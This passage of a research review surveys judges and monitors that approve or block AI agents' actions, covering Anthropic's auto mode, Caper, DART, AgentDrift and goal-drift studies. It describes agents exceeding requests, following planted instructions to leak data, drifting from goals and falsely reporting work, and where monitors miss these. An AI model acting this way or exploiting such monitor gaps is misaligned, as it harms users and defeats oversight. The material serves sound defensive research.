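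Parker claims that text on the web can't poison the critic directly, but it could still do so indirectly. A website chooses the labels on its buttons, and the planner, which has read the page, chooses the details of the action. Any of this that reaches the metadata gives an attacker a limited way to influence the critic. The critic also has less context, which Parker considers acceptable because it has the simpler job of approving or rejecting one action. He gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often the missing context matters.

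Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Its classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and launches of other agents. Auto mode also suspends some permissions users had already set, such as a rule allowing any Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

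The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's other text and all tool results. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by asserting that it owned the branch it was about to delete. It removed tool results because hostile text enters through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent follows it. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still reject the action, because nothing the user wrote calls for sending passwords to an outside address.

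This makes it harder to judge actions that rely on something the agent looked up. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got it from the cluster's list of jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against injection.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, which made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Removing the user's messages and leaving only tool calls gave the lowest miss rate of all, but the classifier then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for. This is to be expected when a judge can recognize dangerous actions but has no record of what the user asked for.

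Ning and colleagues' judge improved with more context, unlike the judge in these tests. Part of the difference comes from the actions, since a shell command contains far more information about what it does than a click. Anthropic also reports only the combined effect of adding the agent's messages and the tool results. The agent's excuses may have caused most of the harm, and tool results alone might have been harmless or even useful.

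Reasoning withheld from the judge can still be useful for other purposes. Anthropic treats monitoring of the chain of thought as a complement to its classifier. The classifier can catch a forbidden action even if the agent hides its reasons, and monitoring the reasoning may reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless.

### When the command doesn't show its effect

Anthropic instructs the classifier to assess what an action would do, not just how the command reads. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script, which it can see because the agent wrote it in a tool call. Code that was already in the project doesn't appear in any tool call, so the classifier may have to judge it by the program's name alone.

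In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` does depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its whole history. A judge that reads only the request and the command gets identical input in both cases, so it can be right in both only by chance.

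Before deciding whether to accept a command's result, the Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there without network access. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. A program condenses this record, which can run to tens of kilobytes or more, into a report of at most 8 kilobytes. The judge then reads the report with the user's task, the command and the earlier history. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In one recorded case, Caper blocked a script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies but read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside addresses.

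To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file. They paired each with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions. The gap was smaller on SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks that wasn't built around hidden code, where the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% with the best of the others. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results here don't measure the classifier that Anthropic ships.

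They also found that showing the judge a command's observed effects reduced both harm and the blocking of safe commands, while showing it predicted effects reduced only harm. This is a problem for judges that rely on a model to predict consequences, as DeAction does in difficult cases. But observing the effects first requires a trial run in a snapshot, which works only where the system can undo the result. That rules out actions such as sending an email or paying a bill.

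Anthropic took a more modest step in the same direction in August 2026. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard work, so it can tell whether unsaved changes would be lost. It also receives a note before the agent uploads code on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after a round of improvements that consisted mainly of this added context. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

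Anthropic's classifier did worse with the full tool results and the agent's messages, and better with a few selected facts about the environment. A likely reason is that software picks these facts and states them briefly. An attacker who can write a whole web page has much more room to influence a judge than one who can affect only a file name or a repository's visibility.

### A quick check followed by a slow one

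Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs unless the model flags it, in which case the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

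Anthropic published error rates in March 2026 for the first stage alone and for both together:

| | Acceptable actions blocked, real use (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions missed, real sessions (52) | Data leaks missed, synthetic (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged. It can release them but can't block anything new, so it can reduce false positives only at the risk of more misses. Going by the figures, its reasoning released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. In a session with 100 acceptable calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block eight or nine, but with both stages most such sessions would have no wrongful blocks. Anthropic accepted more misses in return, and describes the 17% miss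 rate as "the honest number".

Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because the classifier mistook a remark for consent. Reasoning may make this error more likely, because a model that searches for a justification has more chances to find a bad one. The published figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

DeAction shows a similar trade-off. Its quick check approves actions that are clearly part of the task and sends the rest for a longer analysis. Alone, the quick check caught 86.7% of the misaligned steps in a sample, but only 70.6% of its flags were correct. Adding the longer analysis raised the share of correct flags to 85.4% but lowered the share of misaligned steps caught to 75.1%. Applying the longer analysis to every step gave almost the same accuracy as this two-stage process, but took 13.1 seconds per step instead of 11.3. The two-stage process should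 save more time in ordinary use, where far fewer steps are misaligned than in the benchmark.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from nine misses in 52 runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8%, four would be 7.7%), so it is presumably an average over several runs.

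Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect. Anthropic then used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and to compare different inputs, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases. All the sessions came from one company, whose engineers may give instructions differently from other users.

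Larger sets measure something else. The 1,000 synthetic data-leak attempts that Anthropic generated, many of them disguised, include none of the misunderstandings that arise in real work. Qu and colleagues' 500 scenarios cover 24 kinds of overeager behaviour, but they test agents rather than judges. To test a judge with them, someone would have to collect the agents' actions and have the judge rule on each one.

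### When one agent delegates to another

A coding agent often hands part of its work to a second agent, or subagent. The subagent receives its instructions where a user's request would normally appear. A judge that reads user messages and tool calls would then treat the first agent's instructions as the user's, and any action that follows them would look authorised.

Suppose the agent paying the electricity bill decides that a standing order would be useful and tells a subagent to set one up. If the agent proposed this action itself, the judge could see that the user's request doesn't mention future payments. But the only request in the subagent's context is "set up a monthly payment to the supplier", and the action matches it.

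Auto mode therefore checks the order when the first agent issues it. At that point the classifier still has the user's real messages, so it can identify the order as the agent's own choice and refuse the delegation. The subagent's actions then go through the same classifier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that the first agent's auto mode overrides any looser settings the subagent has.

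How well the check at delegation works depends on how specific the order is. "Pay £84.60 to the account on this bill" leaves little room for error, but "Sort out the electricity account" might pass as a loose description of the user's task, and the subagent's judge could then accept a standing order or a change of supplier as part of it. Passing along the user's original words with the order would give that judge a better basis for checking the subagent's actions, but also more to read.

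Auto mode runs a second check when the subagent finishes, because text the subagent read along the way may have hijacked it after a harmless start. The classifier reviews all of the subagent's actions before the results go back to the first agent. If it finds a problem, it still returns the results but puts a warning in front of them, which can keep the first agent from trusting a false result. The warning comes too late to stop anything the subagent has already done, such as forwarding the mailbox when it was only supposed to find the bill.

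## What only the whole sequence shows

When a subagent finishes, auto mode's classifier reviews all of its actions together. Most checks look at one proposed action at a time, and some departures from a task can get past every such check. Four kinds could occur while an agent pays the electricity bill:

- Harm accumulates from acceptable steps. The agent saves a bank statement in a folder with the bill, and later shares the folder with a flatmate who wants to see the bill.
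- The agent leaves out a required step. It pays without looking at recent payments, and the user had already paid.
- An instruction takes effect much later. The agent reads a planted instruction while searching the mail, carries on as normal, and obeys it only after paying the bill.
- The agent drifts, as in the supplier comparison.

### Harm that builds up from acceptable steps

Siu and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later runs a command that opens the whole repository to everyone on the system. Each action may serve the user's task, and the copy does no harm while only the right people can read the repository. The later command exposes the file, though it would have been harmless if the repository had held nothing sensitive.

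A judge could miss this even with the full history. In their framework, H_a and H_Tr can both correctly return 1 here, because they test whether the action and the trajectory serve the goal, not what the environment will look like afterwards. Before the second command runs, the judge also needs to check what is in the repository and who will be able to read it.

To answer that, the judge has to track the environment's state, which the trajectory records only partly. In the framework, each action produces both a new state and an observation, but only the observation enters the trajectory. A successful copy may return no output. Other people and programs also change the state while the agent works. For example, an agent may confirm that a file belongs to the user, but someone may replace it before the agent uses it.

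*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, 2026) measures how much inspecting the environment adds to harm detection. Setia kept the judge model and the list of harm types the same and varied only what the judge could observe. In two simulated environments, a judge that read the trajectory found 53% of the confirmed harms. Adding the findings of a second judge, which could inspect the environment but not the trajectory, raised this to 94%. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the share rose from 67% to 77%. Adding a second judge can't lower the share of harms found, and it can produce more false alarms. But the 41-point increase in the simulated environments suggests that the trajectory alone often doesn't reveal the harm. The second judge inspects what an agent has left behind, so it finds harm that has already happened.

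The facts that make an action harmful can also be scattered across what the agent reads. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, builds its tasks to meet a formal condition. If I is the user's instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the screens the agent sees, then:

- harm(I) = false
- harm(oᵢ) = false for every i
- harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

Each task puts a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them on different pages. For example, a task might show a guest's nut allergy on one page, a dish's ingredients on another and the guest's order on a third. Every task also has a harmless twin that changes one fact about the object. In this example, the twin's dish would contain no nuts. An agent that refuses every order would fail the twins, as would a judge that always objects.

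Information the agent has gathered can also make an ordinary action harmful. In an example from *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a user asks for a summary of customer feedback for the product team. The agent collects internal notes, extracts customers' identifiers and accepts a planted instruction to share the summary outside the company. The final call just sends a summary to a recipient. A judge that sees only this call may let it through, because the leak depends on what the summary contains and who was supposed to receive it.

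One response is to add up small warning signs over the run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, do this with the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Their monitor, DART, measures how far each new piece of context moves these activations in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. It then sums the movements:

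Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ

DART raises an alarm when the running total Aₜ passes a threshold. Harmless steps don't score exactly zero, so if each one contributes a small amount b, the total shifts by about b × t after t steps, which can hide one large jump. This happened in a test where attackers' instructions made up a small part of otherwise ordinary runs. With one model, harmless steps scored about −6 on average, so the total fell throughout the run. In all 40 harmful runs, it was highest at the start, usually before any attack had arrived.

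The researchers corrected the direction so that ordinary steps averaged about zero and their main variations no longer counted. Across six models, this raised the share of attacks caught on this benchmark from 7–40% to 60–85%, with no false alarms. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents don't have. But a judge that reads text faces a similar problem, because it has to know what ordinary work looks like before it can interpret a series of small oddities.

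### A required step that never happened

When an agent skips an action, a check on proposed actions has nothing to examine. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk for refunds to test whether judges notice skipped actions. A written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible. The agent must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or pass the case on if the customer isn't eligible, and tell the customer only what the record supports. As with a real payment system, the refund tool works whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, so skipping the check causes no error.

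Mohammadi started with runs from a scripted agent that handles every case correctly. Single edits to these runs created six types of fault, with 50 runs of each, and another 100 runs were left unedited. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters then served as both an outcome judge and a step judge. The outcome judge read only the request and the final reply. The step judge read everything and was told to check each step against the procedure.

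| Injected fault | Changes the reply? | Outcome judge flagged | Step judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing | Yes | 100% | 96% |
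| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None | – | 33% | 0% |

The outcome judge appears to catch about three-quarters of the refunds issued without an eligibility check. It can't have detected any of them, because the request and reply are identical to those in the correct run. It was simply suspicious of many replies that announced a refund, and it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

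Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, Δ is 0 for the outcome judge and 1 for the step judge. The 14-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably produce different flag rates. But no model could raise the outcome judge's expected Δ above 0 on these faults, because the judge's input is the same for the faulty run and the correct one.

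The step judge also had different instructions, so Mohammadi ran another experiment to separate their effect from that of seeing the steps. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it caught all 100 runs with a skipped eligibility check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. The judge had to look for the missing step to notice a less conspicuous omission like this one.

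The judge that checked each step often failed to check the agent's reply. Mohammadi used four invented promises, and the step judge caught the one about an apology voucher all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed in its reply that it had cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no subscription. The judge went through the six steps, found them all correct and passed the run. The false report about the electricity bill is a similar failure, so a judge should compare the agent's closing message with the bank's confirmation as a separate task.

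Omissions by a real agent were harder to catch than the injected ones. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model act as the agent in 60 cases, and a program that checked the written rules found 13 faulty runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early on a case it should have passed on to someone else. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of them, although it caught 44 of the 50 injected early stops in the same round of tests. The injected stops are easier to spot because they end with a message that the agent is still looking into the matter. In the seven runs the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and sent a reply that read like a resolution. The numbers are small, and the model was judging its own work.

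Even this judge had a written list of the required steps, which a judge of everyday tasks lacks. The user with the electricity bill never wrote that the agent must check for an earlier payment, so the judge would have to infer which missing steps matter. Requiring a fixed sequence is too crude. Mohammadi wrote a rule that demanded the scripted agent's exact order of steps. It caught every run in which the agent skipped the policy and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But on the real agent's runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 in which the other rules had found no fault, mostly because the agent had passed on the same case more than once.

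### An instruction that takes effect later

An agent that obeys a planted instruction may not do so at once, or for the rest of the run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, published 12,536 synthetic trajectories for testing whether a detector can follow such cases. A language model wrote them all, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. Each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels:

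- B, benign: the step serves the user's task.
- I, injection point: the step returns a planted instruction that the agent later acts on.
- H, hijacked: the action serves the planted instruction.
- F, failed injection: the step returns a planted instruction that the agent refuses.

The order of the labels defines the type of trajectory. In one full hijack, a user wants to apply for a loan and find out the fees. The lookup returns the fees along with a fake policy with an instruction to send sensitive information to a "security audit" address, and the agent adds this address as a payee. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps, notices something is wrong and returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues with the task after reading the instruction, takes a single hijacked step later and then resumes the task.

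Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple classifier that ignores the order of the steps. It uses six surface features, including the trajectory's length, messages to addresses outside the user's contacts and their organisations, and the number of suspicious words. In the table, a plus sign means one or more steps with that label, and the last column gives results on the data set aside for testing.

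| Type | Order of labels | Trajectories | Flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B+ I H+ | 3,136 | 88.0% |
| Delayed execution | B+ I B+ H B+ | 900 | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack | B+ I, one or two H, B+ | 1,500 | 8.2% |
| Failed attack | B+ F B+ | 1,500 | 18.7% |
| Hard negative | B+ | 1,500 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary benign | B+ | 4,000 | 10.5% |

The classifier flagged partial hijacks slightly less often than benign trajectories. By the reasoning behind Mohammadi's Δ, even the 8.2% probably doesn't reflect detection, although these trajectories aren't matched pairs. The classifier also flagged failed attacks more often than benign trajectories, because the attacker's words are in the record even when the agent refuses to follow them.

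Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that detecting the harder attacks requires a model of the sequence. But they didn't test a detector that reads the steps in order, so their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these surface features aren't enough. A good check of single actions might catch many of the delayed attacks. If the agent pays the electricity bill and forwards the mailbox three steps later, the forwarding is as clearly outside the request as it would have been earlier.

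A judge needs the full history when a late action looks like part of the task, such as a payment to an account number from an email the agent read ten steps earlier. It also needs the history when a hijacked agent has returned to the user's task, because the last few steps look normal even though the agent may already have sent the user's emails to a stranger. Anyone trying to undo the damage has to know where the injected instruction entered and which later steps it caused.

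The hard negatives in the table are legitimate trajectories that look like attacks. In one, a user asks for a summary of an email thread that includes a request to forward a document for approval to an audit address at the user's own company. Of the hard negatives, 97.3% contain at least one term from a list of 26 suspicious words and phrases, compared with 71.0% of the successful attacks. To tell the two apart, a detector needs information about who the user's contacts are and which organisations they belong to, which each trajectory includes. In the loan example, this information shows that the payee's address resembles the bank's addresses but isn't one of them.

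Llama 3.3 70B generated the data and later reviewed it against a checklist for each type of trajectory. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, citing their suspicious content and in some cases recommending a malicious label. It also rejected 96.4% of the full hijacks. The reasons it gave included attacks being too obvious and errors in label order that a program had shown not to exist. Pinjari and Saint-Germain then audited 1,200 trajectories by hand and found 99.6% of them correctly labelled, so they ignored the model's verdicts.

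These rejections don't measure how often a judge would block legitimate work, because the model was checking a dataset's quality, not deciding whether an agent could proceed. The model is also old. But the data included the facts showing that the hard negatives were legitimate, and the model still reacted to the alarming words.

The dataset has other weaknesses as training data for a detector. An invented web domain appears in 28.9% of the planted instructions, so a detector could do well by memorising it. Because of a flaw in how the researchers generated the data, a program that looked only at the fictional user's details could tell with 86.1% accuracy whether a trajectory was a successful attack. The trajectories are also short, at 3 to 11 steps, and the planted instruction nearly always arrives at step 2 or 3. "Delayed" therefore means a gap of a few steps, and the dataset offers little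 evidence about instructions that resurface after hundreds.

### Drift away from the goal

Goal drift is hard to catch in progress because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions" (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). To measure it, researchers need a task in which an agent's choices reveal which goal it is following. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two.

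In one setting, the agent received news and emails over 30 rounds of trading that argued for the other goal, without ever instructing it to switch. In another, its instructions told it to pursue the other goal temporarily, as a means to its real goal, and to return once it had reached a certain target. Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways, comparing each test run with a baseline run without pressure or detours:

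- Drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(test), where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If the agent invested 80% this way in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline), where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suit the temporary goal.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, action scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Negative scores count as zero. Telling the agent to completely ignore the other goal reduced drift in all four models.

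Even these strict instructions didn't prevent drift after a detour, though, and longer detours led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of 16 rounds. In 240 runs with detours of up to 64 rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions and only occasionally failed to sell old stocks. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions. A judge that checked only the agent's purchases would have approved many of these runs, even though the portfolio was still full of stocks the agent should have sold.

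The researchers then tested whether the agents drifted because the goal had become too distant in the text. When they replaced the detour with a meaningless message of equal length, most drift scores were much lower, so distance alone was a poor explanation. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies during the detour with repeated nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern in their own earlier replies. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a finding that fits this evidence. In a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs that broke down, with no clear link to how full the model's context was.

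If agents copy the pattern in their record, a record from another agent should affect them too. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in March 2026 with the same trading simulation and newer models. They scored the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total money

The score is 0 if everything fits the goal and 1 if nothing does, and an agent that corrects itself can return to 0. Under pressure alone, the newer models stayed at or near 0 for all 30 rounds, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the model continue from there for 10 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude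 Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

Combining a long detour with an inherited record was harder still. The models inherited a record in which GPT-4o mini had pursued the temporary goal for 32 rounds, followed by 10 rounds in which it should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of 0 within the next 10 rounds. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. Replacing a drifting agent with a better one therefore may not fix the problem if the new agent receives the old one's record.

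How far this generalises is unclear. The first of these tests used a single GPT-4o mini run as the inherited record, and another record might have had a different effect. Some of the apparent drift was confusion about the task, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a second simulation, agents had to rank emergency room patients in a queue, and the score was the share of possible ordering errors. Most models recovered from the inherited record in this simulation. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to put the most severely ill first. An agent that gave priority to the sickest patient therefore counted as drifting, because the score measures adherence to the assigned goal and not whether that goal is good.

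In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 rounds, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old one. Their later actions matched their earlier ones, so a judge that looked for sudden changes in behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

Asking the agent what it is trying to do helps only partly. When Arike and colleagues asked this at the end of each run, the answers tracked the drift scores well, and GPT-4o mini stated a goal that didn't match its instructions in most runs. But several models tested by Menon and colleagues named the correct goal while holding the wrong stocks, so a judge that relied on their statements would have passed them.

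The judge can also lose track of the goal. *The Horizon Gap* lists compression of an agent's context as one cause of drift, and Anthropic's warning about lost boundaries describes the same danger. If compression removes a boundary the user set, a judge that reads the same shortened record as the agent can't apply it. The system should therefore store the user's request and its boundaries separately and show them to the judge in full.

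### What the judge has to keep in view

A judgement over a whole sequence has to take account of the following:

- **The user's current goal, in the user's own words.** An agent's earlier behaviour is a poor standard for its next step, since several of Menon and colleagues' models copied a drifting record or continued with a goal that had changed.
- **The state of the environment.** In Siu and colleagues' example, whether it is safe to open the repository depends on what is already in it. Setia's trajectory judge found only 53% of confirmed harms without a look at the environment.
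- **Facts from different places.** In *SEAM*'s tasks, no single screen reveals the harm.
- **Steps that are missing.** Mohammadi's step-checking judge missed 7 of the 13 runs in which a real agent had stopped too early, and the agents in Arike and colleagues' simulation drifted mostly by failing to sell.
- **The final message, compared with the record.** Mohammadi's step judge caught three of the four invented promises only once in 42 runs.
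- **Where each instruction came from, and what the agent did with it.** The surface classifier in Pinjari and Saint-Germain's tests missed most delayed and partial hijacks, and it raised more false alarms when the agent had refused an attack.
- **The people and organisations the user deals with.** This information separates a company's own audit address from an attacker's imitation, and the model that rejected 1,494 of 1,500 hard negatives failed to use it.
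- **What ordinary work looks like.** Before Wang and colleagues corrected for the small shifts that harmless steps cause, their monitor caught at most 40% of the attacks scattered through ordinary runs.

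## How accurate the judges are

To measure a judge's errors, researchers need to know the correct verdicts. This is easy for the forwarded mailbox, which almost anyone would call wrong, but many test cases are less clear. They get the correct verdicts by asking people to read the runs, planting faults themselves or asking other models, and each method can bias the score.

### Where the labels come from

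People who label a finished run can be swayed by hindsight. Someone who has watched an agent set up a standing order without any ill effects may decide that the user probably wanted it. *MobileGrail*'s labelling protocol guards against this by fixing a statement of what the request permits before the annotator sees the run. It also hides the agent's reasoning from the annotator, so the agent's justifications can't influence the label. Even a careful reader depends on the log, and Qu and colleagues point out that the verdict leaves out any action the log misses.

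Planting faults in runs produces labels without anyone having to read the runs. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) starts with a correct trajectory and damages it in one of nine ways, such as changing an argument, swapping a tool or cutting the run off halfway, so the original is better by construction. KC acknowledges that the method doesn't cover subtle faults. The labels also mark a damaged trajectory only as worse than the original, which doesn't mean it is unacceptable. For example, one of the nine changes adds redundant steps, which wastes time but which most users wouldn't consider a departure from the task.

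Planting can also leave marks that give the answer away, as the fictional users' details did in AgentDrift. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found two such problems in their own benchmark, *CatchBench*. In one part, judges must identify which of an agent's declared capabilities its task doesn't need. In one of six data sources, the needed capability always came first in the list, so a rule based only on order found all 510 unneeded ones without a false alarm. In another part, the researchers planted faults in real runs by changing which earlier event a step depended on, and a simple check for broken links found every changed step. Because a judge can score well on such data by picking up on how it was built, a high score doesn't show how well the judge understands agents.

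Labels from other models cost little, but they inflate the scores of judges that resemble the labeller. For some of their data, Zhao and colleagues marked a capability as unneeded only if two models agreed. Either model would have found all the marked capabilities if tested on these labels, so the researchers tested a different one. This doesn't remove the bias completely, since models from different companies may share preferences.

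Code can sometimes determine whether an agent met the user's goal. On OpenComputer's desktop tasks, coded checks matched people's verdicts more often than a model judge did. But no coded check exists for whether a user would have agreed to an action.

### When people disagree about permission

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, asked three computer science students whether an agent should take a proposed action, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on 79 of 156 scenarios. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

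The benchmark includes pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 p.m. after the user has asked either for that change or only for a review of the calendar and a report of any conflicts. Across the 12 pairs that varied the request, the share of students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the user hadn't asked for the action. A majority still approved 8 of the 12 unrequested actions. The rate at which the ten tested models chose to act fell much further, by 78 to 100 percentage points.

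Who gets those eight cases wrong depends on how the correct label is chosen. A judge that blocks everything the user didn't ask for is wrong if the label is the majority's answer, while the students are wrong if the label follows the stricter rule that Anthropic gives its classifier. Three students are too few to show what users in general would accept.

Disagreement among the students also limits how high a meaningful score can be. Each student agreed with the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios, and the best model agreed with the majority on 73.4%. A judge that scored 95% on such labels would probably have learned the habits of these three people. An ordinary score can also mislead. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a rule that searches for a few risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the majority 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the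 ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

Labels can instead preserve the disagreement between annotators. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) collected answers from fifteen people about how far a shopping agent may go without checking with the user. When the price was unusual, 24 answers were against buying, 23 were for asking first and 15 were for buying automatically. A majority-vote label would have been "don't buy", which 39% of the answers supported. The study instead scored each model against every annotator.

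Models judge far more accurately when someone has written down what the agent may do. On cases that a stated policy decides, three of the models Pochampally tested reached a balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. Many of a judge's apparent errors may therefore occur because nobody stated what was allowed.

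### StepGuard and its mistakes

Few studies examine a judge's errors one by one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *StepGuard* for a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that they trained to label both proposed actions and finished trajectories as safe or unsafe. The model's instructions count exceeding the authorised scope as unsafe.

Real unsafe runs are rare, so a larger model, GLM-5.1, generated them for StepGuard's training. It planned a task with exactly one unsafe action, then generated the agent's actions and most of the tools' responses. Starting just before the unsafe action, it also wrote two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses and another where it identifies the risk and finds a safe way to continue. A separate harmless run used the same tools, so that StepGuard wouldn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. The training set contained 7,000 examples,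 half of them safe.

GLM-5.1 also labelled the steps and checked the quality of the results. In one batch, GLM-5.1 and a set of fixed rules together rejected 69% of the groups of runs. This filtering removes bad data, but it may also remove the borderline cases that are most useful for training a judge.

After a first round of training, StepGuard was right on 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever kind it was currently getting wrong more often. This brought the figures to 86.4% and 78.4%, so the judge raised fewer false alarms and missed more. Its accuracy on five benchmarks was close to that of the much larger GPT-5.4:

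| Benchmark | What the judge reads | StepGuard | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | One action, with possible planted instructions | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | One action, with possibly harmful requests | 73.8% | 68.8% |
| R-Judge | A whole trajectory | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| ASSE-Security | A whole trajectory | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| ATBench | A whole trajectory, often long | 71.2% | 65.9% |

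Measured accuracy depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the choice of judge. On 100 human-labelled runs from a different source, StepGuard was right 82% of the time. It flagged 12 of the 50 safe runs and missed 6 of the 50 unsafe ones.

When StepGuard checked a working agent's actions on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 1.2% and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. On a benchmark about harmful requests, false alarms reduced completion of the harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%.

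Zheng and colleagues read all 575 of StepGuard's errors on the five benchmarks. Of the 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, such as those that move money. Another 25.7% were runs in which the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. In 20.8%, StepGuard mistook poor work, such as an inefficient plan, for a safety problem. StepGuard thus flagged too many runs because of how they looked, even though its training data included harmless runs with the same tools.

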